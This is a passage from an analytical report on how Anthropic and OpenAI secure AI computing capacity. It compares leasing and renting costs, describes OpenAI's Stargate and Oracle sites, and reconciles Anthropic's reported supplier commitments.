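The contracts also differ in length. Anthropic can leave Nscale's campus after six years. In Kentucky, its chips may be obsolete after five years, with 15 years left on the building lease. Those 15 years would cost about $36 million per megawatt, more than the first set of chips. The remaining lease is valuable if Anthropic wants to install new chips in a building that already has power, but otherwise it is a burden.

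### When renting becomes cheaper

The table changes one assumption at a time and compares the result with Nscale's $16.3 million.

| Assumption | Starting value | A worse case, and the annual cost of leasing per megawatt | Renting is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life of the chips | 5 years | 4 years: $14.1 million | The chips last less than about 3.2 years |
| Interest rate | 6% | 13%: $13.9 million | The rate is above about 23% |
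| Delay while the lab is already paying for chips | None | 12 months: $14.3 million | The delay is longer than about 20 months |
| Use of the leased site compared with the rented one | Equal | 85% as much: $14.5 million | The leased site is used less than 75% as much |

Chip life matters most because it is so uncertain. Measured AI puts the life of these chips at around four years, a year less than the TPU lease. Renters face this risk too, because Nscale's contract runs for six years and is for a particular generation of Nvidia chips. If both kinds of chip became useless after three years, Anthropic would still owe Nscale three years' rent, about $49 million per megawatt. On the leased TPUs it would owe two more years' payments, about $16 million, plus rent on a building that it could fill with newer chips. The 3.2-year threshold therefore applies only if the renter can return the chips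 then.

Interest makes less difference than one might expect. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt trades at about 8.5%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Raising the rate on all the chips to 8.5% would add only $0.6 million a year. UA.News reported that Anthropic can also cover lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Even at 13% throughout, the direct lease would be $2.4 million cheaper than renting from Nscale. Finding lenders willing to provide the money is a bigger obstacle than the rate they charge.

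A delay is expensive if the chips arrive before the building is ready, because each idle megawatt of chips costs about $700,000 a month ($8.2 million a year). The lenders behind the TPU purchase reduce this risk by releasing their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so Anthropic should not be paying for all the equipment while waiting for one late building.

How much of the time the machines are in use affects the cost of renting and leasing almost equally, because the lab pays for idle machines either way. Peterson assumes that Anthropic's machines are in use 60% of the time, which brings the cost of a megawatt-year of actual work to $27.2 million rented and $20.5 million leased. Leasing loses its advantage only if the lab's own site has many more failures than the cloud company's, or if the lab could instead rent machines and cancel when it has no work for them.

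Even if Nscale's price did not rise, electricity would have to cost nearly eight times as much to close the gap. In Kentucky, though, the utility can cut power to the data centre before it cuts power to households in an emergency. A few lost hours a year matter little, but they are among the costs the table leaves out.

Several problems can occur together, and none of the following would be surprising in an industry this new. If the chips last four years, interest is 8.5% and the lab loses the first six months to a delay, the direct lease costs $16.1 million, a saving of only about 1%.

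### What a month is worth

These comparisons leave out how soon the capacity is available, which matters to a company with customers waiting. *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* (Vaughan, The Information, October 2026) argues that every server Anthropic starts using sooner "could be wildly profitable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the calculation for the River Bend campus, which Hut 8 is building in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable capacity. If the campus opened a month early and Anthropic used all of it to serve customers, the extra revenue would be $1.3 billion or more. Leasing the chips would cost about $200 million a month, leaving a gross margin of about 85%.

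The $200 million looks low for the whole cost of the site, since 245 megawatts would cost $333 million a month at Nscale's price. Even at that price, one extra month would leave Anthropic with nearly $1 billion. Leasing directly saves $4 million per megawatt-year, or about $1 billion a year for a site of this size. Over a five-year chip lease, that saving would roughly equal the gain from opening five months earlier. If Anthropic could rent the same capacity six months sooner than it could open its own site, it should rent, despite the higher price.

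Opening a site early is valuable because of the shortage. When a company has more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic says it does, each new machine brings in revenue that would otherwise be lost or go to a competitor. If the company had idle machines, opening another site early would bring in no extra sales, and the cheapest site would be the best one.

Some evidence suggests that customers were waiting. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) reported that when Anthropic obtained extra capacity from SpaceX, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for most of Claude Code's paying subscribers and removed a peak-hour restriction. The price Anthropic paid is stronger evidence. ActuIA (2026) put the original contract at $1.25 billion a month for a 300-megawatt cluster of mostly older chips, available in less than a month. That is $50 million per megawatt-year,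 three times Nscale's price. The payments may also cover part of a second cluster, but even if they bought twice as much capacity, Anthropic was paying 50% more than Nscale charges in order to get the machines at once.

The $1.3 billion is probably too high for a typical month, because most of Anthropic's computing power goes to training and research, which bring in no immediate revenue. Peterson estimates that two gigawatts would bring in $45 billion a year, assuming Anthropic sells half of its capacity. At the same ratio, River Bend would bring in about $460 million a month. Anthropic would keep about $130 million of that after paying Nscale's price, and five years of savings from direct leasing would then be worth more than opening three years earlier. The Information's assumption fits better if Anthropic already has enough machines for training and can use all the new ones for waiting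 customers than if its researchers are also waiting for machines.

If a five-year chip lease begins when the machines arrive, starting a month early also means finishing a month early. Anthropic then gains a month of sales during the shortage but loses a month five years later, when the chips are old and computing power may be cheap. This is still worthwhile, but the gain is less than a month's full revenue.

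Renting from a cloud company is also not always faster than securing a data centre of one's own, so developers do not always have to choose between price and speed. River Bend should start delivering capacity in the second quarter of 2027, and the Kentucky site in late 2027. Anthropic has signed with Nscale, Lambda, TeraWulf and Hut 8's partners at the same time, so it can use whatever is ready first without guessing which supplier will be late.

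The cost advantage of leasing should matter more once supply catches up with demand and developers can no longer count on selling every extra month of capacity. Anthropic's Kentucky lease will last well into the 2040s, long enough to install several generations of chips. Whether the lease saves money over that time depends mostly on the price of chips that nobody has designed yet and on whether Anthropic still has enough work to use the whole building.

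## What has OpenAI obtained since it announced Stargate?

Most of Anthropic's directly leased sites are still under construction. OpenAI started about a year earlier, so it has more results to judge. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Almost two years later, it uses one very large campus in Abilene, Texas, and has contracts for many times as much capacity elsewhere. It owns none of the campuses that are open or under construction.

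### The announcement, and a site already under way

OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House with Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. According to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, the partners planned to build 20 data centres in four years. SoftBank would raise the money, Oracle would provide the hardware and software, and OpenAI would use the computing power. The target was 10 gigawatts, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion a gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $440 billion, so $500 billion was a reasonable price for the whole plan, including chips.

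Work at Abilene began about eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. Lancium, a former crypto miner, owns the land and leases it to Crusoe, another former miner that now builds data centres, BeBeez reported. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the buildings and raised $15 billion for them, according to Insider.gr, citing a Financial Times report of May 2025. Oracle agreed to rent the buildings for 15 years and planned to fill them with about 400,000 Nvidia chips, costing about $40 billion. OpenAI buys the computing power from Oracle.

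OpenAI uses the whole Abilene campus as a cloud customer, leasing neither the buildings nor the chips. W.Media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* names Oracle as the operator, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) treats Oracle as the owner of the chips and not the operator of the facility. Both can be right, because Oracle runs the computers and another company, presumably Crusoe, looks after the buildings' power and cooling.

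### Lenders preferred Oracle

During 2025, OpenAI employees travelled around the country looking for sites that could hold campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts and get much of their power by 2026 or 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI.

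The cost of borrowing ended the plan. OpenAI calculated that it would pay a large premium to raise the money on its own, and lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. The Decoder reports instead that lenders refused to fund OpenAI's sites at all, but in both accounts OpenAI needed another company's credit.

In July 2025 OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Oracle rents the buildings from developers and buys the chips. OpenAI owns neither, but it reportedly shares the risk of cost overruns and the benefit of any savings with Oracle. If a site cost $1 billion more than planned, the cloud company would bear all of it under an ordinary cloud contract. Under an equal split, OpenAI would owe $500 million, though the companies have not published the actual split.

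Reports of the price vary. RCR Wireless' *That $30 billion a year Oracle deal?* (2025) put it at $30 billion a year. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) gives a later figure of $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027. If the 4.5 gigawatts are IT capacity, $300 billion is $13.3 million per megawatt-year, a little less than the $16.3 million that Anthropic pays Nscale. At $30 billion a year, Oracle would receive only $6.7 million per megawatt-year, which would barely pay for the chips. The larger figure is therefore more likely to be the price of the full capacity, and $30 billion may be the price for a year in which Oracle has delivered only part of it.

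Oracle's capacity will come mainly from four campuses: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that all four were under construction and none was open.

### The compromise in Milam County

OpenAI still hoped to build one site itself, a gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. In September and October 2025, OpenAI's team flew to Japan several times to negotiate with Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, in sessions that reportedly lasted hours.

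They announced a compromise on 9 January 2026. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops power plants and data centres, would build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI would design it and lease 1.2 gigawatts of its capacity. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the subsidiary, according to SB Energy (2026).

OpenAI also received warrants, which give it the right to buy shares in SB Energy at a set price. They were worth $3.6 billion when issued and $5.5 billion by the end of June 2026, according to W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent, and the discount becomes more valuable if SB Energy does well.

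Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI controls the design of the computing cluster's architecture, the rack layout, the cooling and the power equipment. Cluster architecture means how many chips work as one unit and how they are connected, which affects how large a model they can train. The other three depend on this choice. Racks with more chips draw more electricity and give off more heat, and a building designed for ordinary racks may not supply enough power or cooling. OpenAI can have the building designed around its machines, whereas a tenant that controls only the computers has to accept the building's limits.

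OpenAI controls the design but not the property, so it cannot sell the site or use it as security for a loan. It also depends on SB Energy to raise the money and finish on time. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the leases as "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. They run for 15 years, with two possible extensions of ten years each. OpenAI could therefore pay most of an owner's running costs for 35 years and then hand back the building.

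It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) lists SoftBank as the owner, while Baxtel says OpenAI supplies its own servers and chips. Baxtel is probably right, because its account reflects the leases signed in January 2026, whereas Epoch AI's wider survey of Stargate took ownership details from 2025 announcements. But OpenAI could still be leasing the chips it supplies from someone else.

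Recent news also suggests that OpenAI will choose the chips. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of its own Jalapeno chips in a building it will lease from SB Energy. OpenAI designed Jalapeno with Broadcom to run finished models for customers. The building is probably in Milam County, because SB Energy's Ohio campus will take only Nvidia chips, and SoftBank is the tenant of its other Texas campus, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026).

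SB Energy's lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens for that project. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic, leasing directly cost $12.3 million per megawatt-year with interest at 6%. At 18%, with the same chip costs, the total would be $15.1 million, and most of the saving compared with Nscale's price would disappear. Even though SB Energy is borrowing instead of OpenAI, its lenders still seem to want a high return for the risk.

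No part of Milam was open in July 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect the whole campus to be working until the end of 2028. SB Energy has little experience running data centres. It had none in operation when it filed to go public in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*.

### A site of its own in Georgia?

The Financial Times found that OpenAI had largely given up on the Stargate joint venture and preferred separate deals with Oracle and others, according to EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. One person involved said OpenAI had "sidelined" sites of its own. OpenAI now describes Stargate as an "umbrella" for its computing strategy, so the name covers almost any large data centre it uses.

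OpenAI still plans to develop at least one site itself, though. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, which it says it is "designing and developing". OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, in stages from 2028 to 2032. Staff at the state regulator have since let the contract go ahead. The contract lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1 gigawatt when demand on the grid is high, according to CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center*.

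Camellia could become the first data centre that OpenAI owns, but OpenAI has not settled who will pay for the site or run it. OpenAI has called Camellia a $20 billion investment. At Epoch AI's average costs, the buildings and electrical equipment for a site of Camellia's size would cost about $34 billion, excluding chips, so either the $20 billion covers only part of the project or others will provide the rest. Three residents sued OpenAI and county officials over the project in November, Baxtel reported.

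### The lease in Ohio

OpenAI signed its largest agreement in August 2026, a 20-year lease at the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI (2026) puts its share at about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, almost ten times Abilene's. Some reports call PORTS-Pike a 10-gigawatt campus, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure if they mean total facility power.

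As at Abilene, "operate" can mean running the building, which SB Energy will do, or using the computers inside it, which OpenAI will do. In its announcement OpenAI named Nvidia as the only supplier of AI chips but didn't say who would buy them. At $30 billion a gigawatt, filling the campus once would cost about $240 billion. Nvidia has promised to cover part of SB Energy's losses on the first 4.25 gigawatts of land, power and shell if OpenAI stops paying. Tom's Hardware had concluded from the Milam deal that OpenAI had a full say over what went into its buildings, but under the exclusive deal with Nvidia, OpenAI cannot install Jalapeno or AMD chips in Ohio.

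The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, mostly using existing grid connections, and construction should continue until 2032. OpenAI pays rent only on capacity that SB Energy has finished.

The rest of the campus needs new power plants. SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation, 9.2 gigawatts of it fuelled by natural gas. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the cost at $33 billion for the power plant and $4.2 billion for the lines to connect it. US officials say Japan is funding the gas plants under its 2025 trade deal with the United States (*OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, Axios, 2026).

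Only a fraction of the capacity OpenAI has leased is close to construction. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the developer is seeking permits for a first gas plant of up to 2 gigawatts, and plans to start building in early 2027 and produce the first electricity in the third quarter of 2028. That plant could power about 1.5 gigawatts of computers. Adding the 800 megawatts on existing connections brings the total to 2.3 gigawatts, less than a third of the leased capacity.

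The Department of Energy controls part of the land and had put the old plant on a list of 16 federal sites where it could invite companies to build data centres, as CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* describes. The project is also in FAST-41, a federal programme that sets a common timetable for the agencies that must issue permits. The programme doesn't waive environmental law, and Ohio's environmental regulator has already found one water application incomplete. OpenAI says the development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

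### What gas turbines did for Abilene

OpenAI's partners have already tried building their own power plant at Abilene to avoid waiting for the grid. Crusoe obtained a permit in 2024 for a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site. The wait for the most efficient gas turbines was up to seven years, so it ordered ten smaller ones derived from jet engines. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and their power supplies, describes what happened next in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (June 2026).

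Crusoe finished the first two buildings in about 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. Then the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The next two buildings were due in March 2026 and still weren't online in June, according to Cleanview. A grid-powered campus that Amazon was building for Anthropic in Indiana passed one gigawatt in March. It then had five times Abilene's capacity, although the two projects had started at around the same time.

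The gas plant may have contributed little to the record start, because an existing 200-megawatt substation was enough to power the first two buildings, according to Epoch AI. The plant also seems unlikely to have caused the later delays, since it looked complete in satellite images from March 2026 while work on the other buildings continued.

The Abilene campus fell behind schedule, but its construction was not unusually slow. All eight buildings were originally due to be working by the middle of 2026. Oracle had delivered six by 10 September, with 618 megawatts of IT capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts. That date may be slightly early, since Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November. The project has taken about two and a half years since the land was cleared, and Epoch AI finds that large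 sites typically take two to two and a half years to reach a gigawatt.

Abilene was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said its data centres cost $19.2 billion a gigawatt including the gas plants, and Cleanview compares this with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips. The comparison is a little unfair, because the electricity bills of a data centre on the grid also cover the cost of power plants. Epoch AI's average for everything except the computers is higher, at $14 billion, which leaves a gap of about $5 billion. The planned gas plants in Ohio would cost about $3.6 billion a gigawatt, so generation could account for much of that gap. An extra $5 billion comes to about $650 million a year over the life of a building, or 4% of what Anthropic pays Nscale for the same capacity, and a delay of a few months could easily cost OpenAI more.

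In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand Abilene by 600 megawatts. Talks over financing had dragged on and OpenAI's needs had changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle denied that anything was wrong at the site, and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained in place. Microsoft has since taken the adjoining site.

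The partners are still relying on gas. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that in November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County campus, with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. In March, New Mexico state officials blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to the Doña Ana County site. Builders completed the frame of the first building there in October, so the building could be finished before it has enough gas.

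### How Oracle is paying for its part

Developers and their lenders pay for the buildings up front, so Oracle does not have to. Oracle and its partners have arranged about $72 billion of debt for sites in Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*. Of that, $16.3 billion is for the Michigan campus. US banks pulled back from the Michigan deal because they doubted that demand for AI data centres would last, and the bond investor PIMCO took about $10 billion of the debt.

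Oracle still has to buy the chips. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion that year by selling shares and borrowing, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). In the financial year that ended that spring, it spent $23.7 billion more than its business brought in, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*, and it planned to raise another $40 billion the following year. It reached that target in early November 2026 by selling $10 billion of shares and borrowing $10 billion. Although lenders had preferred Oracle to OpenAI, it borrowed at fairly high rates of 7% to 8.5%.

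On 20 November Oracle declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle probably doesn't have all the cash yet. Chips for 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $135 billion at Epoch AI's average, while the two fundraising plans come to at most $90 billion, and they overlap. Oracle counts credit from its suppliers as funding, and ServerNews describes the statement as covering the current round of investment. Oracle may have to buy later chips with OpenAI's payments for the earlier ones.

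### Many chips on order, few of its own

OpenAI has announced deals for far more chips than its data centres can hold. In late 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of chips, an agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts, and outline terms with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. In January 2026 it added a $10 billion deal with Cerebras, another chip maker, for 750 megawatts. The total is nearly 27 gigawatts, more than 20 times the capacity of Abilene.

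Much of this will reach OpenAI through other companies. As of December 2025, OpenAI had no final agreement with Nvidia and was still getting Nvidia's chips through Oracle and Microsoft, Tom's Hardware reported. In November 2026, the neocloud TensorWave agreed to supply, install and run 457 megawatts of AMD chips for OpenAI for six years, according to Baxtel. Jalapeno may give OpenAI more direct control of its chips, if OpenAI finds a building to house them and a lender to finance them.

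The table breaks down OpenAI's main sites by the four layers of a data centre. Most capacity figures come from Epoch AI, including the one for Shackelford, which is from *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Figures marked "total" are total facility power, and the others are IT capacity.

| Site and capacity | Status in late 2026 | Land, power and shell | Chips | Daily operation | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
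| Abilene, Texas: 824 MW | Open; last buildings just finished or nearly so | Lancium owns the land, Crusoe and Blue Owl the buildings; Oracle leases | Oracle | Oracle runs the computers; probably Crusoe the building | On-site gas and the grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas: 1.4 GW | Under construction; first racks due within weeks | Vantage is the developer | Oracle | Oracle for the computers | On-site gas engines |
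| Doña Ana County, New Mexico: 2.2 GW total | Under construction | STACK is the developer | Oracle | Oracle for the computers | On-site gas; pipeline blocked in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin: 1.3 GW total | Under construction | Vantage is the developer | Oracle | Oracle for the computers | The grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan: 1.4 GW total | Under construction | Related Digital is the developer | Oracle | Oracle for the computers | The grid |
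| Milam County, Texas: 857 MW | Under construction | SB Energy owns; OpenAI leases and designs | Probably supplied by OpenAI | SB Energy for the building | Mostly new plants built by SB Energy |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio: about 8 GW | First 800 MW due in 2028 | SB Energy owns; OpenAI leases | Nvidia chips; buyer not announced | SB Energy for the building | The grid at first, then new gas plants |
| Effingham County, Georgia: 3.2 GW total | Planning; first power due in 2028 | OpenAI is the developer; financing undecided | Not announced | Undecided | Georgia Power |

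## What does Anthropic control, and what does it owe?

Anthropic has begun to lease chips itself and put them in dedicated buildings that partners develop and run, a strategy its October 2026 prospectus calls Anthropic Direct. At most of OpenAI's sites, another company buys the chips. Under Direct, Anthropic chooses the chips and decides what they work on, but it owns almost none of the property. By early November it had committed to pay suppliers of all kinds $895.4 billion, some of it as late as 2045. Perhaps two-fifths of that is for Direct, and more than half will go to companies that sell computing as a service. Very little of the Direct capacity was running by then, so Anthropic still depended on those companies for nearly all its computing.

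### How a Direct site works

A cloud customer gets working computers under one contract, but for a Direct site Anthropic has to arrange the building, the chips and the electricity separately, and find a company to look after the machines. About a dozen such data centres are under construction in North America, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos in November 2026.

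River Bend, a campus Hut 8 is developing in Louisiana, is one of them. About 1,300 people are working there around the clock, on land that was used for timber and hunting a year earlier. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, lists a 15-year lease worth $7 billion and a 330-megawatt supply from the local utility, enough to run and cool 245 megawatts of computers.

Fluidstack rents the River Bend data centre from the landlord and passes it on to Anthropic. It does the same at the five sites behind the $50 billion announcement of November 2025, although Fluidstack (2025) described itself then as "building data centers". Google helped by agreeing to support the rent if Fluidstack stopped paying. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for speed, but it probably also needed the help, since it was still hiring its own data-centre team in February 2026.

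Anthropic has since started leasing data centres without a middleman. Reuters reported that by June 2026 the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases totalling just over a gigawatt, an average of roughly 80 megawatts each. Its Kentucky lease is directly with TeraWulf, and it will also pay rent to the Macquarie venture.

Lake Mariner, in New York State, was probably the first of these sites to operate. In July 2026 it had 42 megawatts, 3% of what the five original sites will have when complete. Anthropic had said these five would open "throughout 2026".

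Securing its own data centres also brings Anthropic some duties that a cloud customer would leave to its supplier. It has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, to bring new power generation online and to use less electricity when demand peaks, IBTimes UK reported. It is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

### Buildings first, chips later

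Anthropic generally commits to a building well before the chips arrive, partly because buildings take longer. Crews began levelling the River Bend site in February 2026, and the first hall should open in the second quarter of 2027. By signing early, Anthropic secures the electricity, which is the scarce part, and can put off at least some decisions about chips until it knows more about what is for sale.

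Securing the building before the chips is also cheaper if the timing goes wrong. River Bend's rent comes to about $470 million a year, while filling it with chips on the terms of Anthropic's first TPU lease would cost about $2 billion a year. If the building is ready six months before the chips, someone pays around $230 million in rent for an empty hall, compared with about $1 billion for idle chips if they are ready six months before the building.

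Anthropic sometimes arranges for chips early. It already expects to receive $125–150 billion worth of TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, although what it pays will depend on how much capacity the suppliers make available.

Either way, Anthropic may have to pay bills before it has working computers to generate revenue. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic warned investors of this risk in its prospectus. A cloud company normally bears that risk for its customers, as Nscale does by billing only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted.

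### $482 million of purchases, $321.4 billion of leases

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, as TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing* reported. On 30 June it also had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic will pay that amount as rent over many years, for assets it doesn't own.

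Suppose a lab signs a five-year chip lease in March, at $1 billion a year, and the chips arrive the following January. In its accounts for the first half of the year, the lab shows no capital expenditure or debt for the chips, but discloses in a note that it has $5 billion of leases that have not begun. When the chips arrive, it records a liability of about $4.2 billion, the five years' rent discounted at 6%. Its capital expenditure on them is still zero, because it hasn't bought anything and US accounting rules put lease payments elsewhere in the cash-flow statement. Anthropic's capital expenditure could therefore stay small even if Direct became its main source of computing power.

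The gap between the two numbers is partly due to the periods they cover, which are half a year for one and up to two decades for the other. A fairer comparison is with the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the same six months, which was about 19 times its spending on property and equipment.

Unless Anthropic made large purchases of its own after June, it is mostly choosing and ordering the chips and cooling systems it is said to be buying for its sites, while investors pay for them and own them. At Epoch AI's average prices, the $482 million would pay for the computers and networking in only a 16-megawatt data centre, and Anthropic must have spent some of it on other things.

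### Reconciling the totals

Newspapers have published at least four totals for Anthropic's commitments within about five weeks. They measure different things.

| Total | First published | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September 2026, from a confidential draft | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, and xAI at its maximum | Nscale, Lambda and leases of buildings |
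| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of deals with various suppliers, and $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Probably deals signed before 2026, and some of the most recent ones |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | Every deal in the prospectus with a named supplier, and the same later TPU capacity | Contracts whose suppliers Anthropic didn't name |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November, in the amended filing | Purchase commitments and leases of all kinds, including some that Anthropic can cancel | $150–175 billion of deals without a fixed price, including the later TPU capacity |

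The first and third totals can be reconciled almost exactly. Nscale and Lambda add $86 billion to the $518 billion, for a total of $604 billion. This is presumably the "$600 billion" of existing commitments in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Between the September draft and the public filing, the maximum for SpaceX (which owns xAI) rose by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion. These increases bring the total to $657 billion, and the later TPU capacity brings it to $782–807 billion. TecnoAndroid calls the $782 billion "leases", but it matches the lower end of Tom's Hardware's sum of all the named deals, including cloud contracts.

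Forlini wrote in Fortune that Anthropic signed $417 billion of the $542–567 billion on 31 December 2025, which can't be right if the other reported figures are. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at about $55 billion at the end of 2025, not counting equipment leases. The other $362 billion would have had to be leases, yet six months later Anthropic had only $321.4 billion of leases waiting to begin, and very few had begun in the meantime. Anthropic most likely signed these deals after 31 December. Companies routinely add a note to their annual accounts about important contracts signed between the end of the year and the day they finish the accounts.

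The mistake matters because it makes Anthropic look more reckless than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) repeats a trade publication's claim that the previous total was $417 billion, which would mean that Anthropic's commitments more than doubled in a week. Anthropic already had $587 billion of commitments at the end of June, made up of $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases. Tom's Hardware counted about $245 billion more signed between then and the October filing, which brings the total before that week to about $830 billion.

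The $895.4 billion is the best of the four totals because it is Anthropic's own and covers the most, but not all of it is firm. According to Infobae, about $213.8 billion can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as financing, finished buildings or regulators' approval. Anthropic must pay the other $682 billion if its suppliers deliver. But National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that the deals without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion. Most of this is for the later TPU capacity, and most of the rest is probably for the AMD agreement, which Anthropic expects to exceed $20 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a still later total of $900.9 billion.

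### When the bills fall due

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. The rest, about half, is due from 2031 to 2045.

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. If its revenue stopped growing now, the next year's payments would use up all of it, before salaries or any other costs. But Anthropic has time to adjust. According to the Financial Times report, it expected to hold $213 billion in cash and investments after selling shares in November. That would cover the first year's payments three times over.

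The balance between Anthropic's computing costs and revenue can change quickly from one quarter to the next. In the first quarter of 2026 the company took in about $1.40 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, judging by the revenue figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* and the half-year computing bill. The figure rose to $2.08 in the second quarter, then fell to about $1.70 in the third because the computing bill jumped from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Between those two quarters, an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

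About half of that $9.9 billion went on capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice, when demand outgrew its long-term contracts. Direct could do more to replace this spending than any other. SpaceX, one of the main short-notice suppliers, seems to have charged at least 50% more per megawatt than Nscale, while a direct lease costs a quarter less than Nscale by the earlier estimate. If all the short-notice capacity was as expensive as SpaceX's, Anthropic could have leased the same amount directly for about half the price and made a profit in the third quarter. But it would have had to order the capacity at least a year earlier, without knowing that it would need it.

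Paying $116 billion a year would take about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times the current pace, if Anthropic earns $1.70 for each dollar it spends on computing. Its revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners quoted by Infobae, expects the company to return to profit within a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink as new machines arrive before the customers who will pay for them.

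### Who gets the money

The next table divides the $895.4 billion among suppliers, using the amounts in the November filing where they had changed.

| Supplier | Commitment, $ billion | Share of total | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | 14% | Cloud service |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 12% | Cloud service |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 5% | Cloud service |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 13% | Rented capacity that SpaceX runs |
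| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 5% | Rented capacity that Nscale runs |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 5% | Rented capacity that Lambda runs |
| Broadcom | About 161.2 | 18% | TPUs on five-year leases |
| Everyone else | About 252 | 28% | Probably buildings, for the most part |

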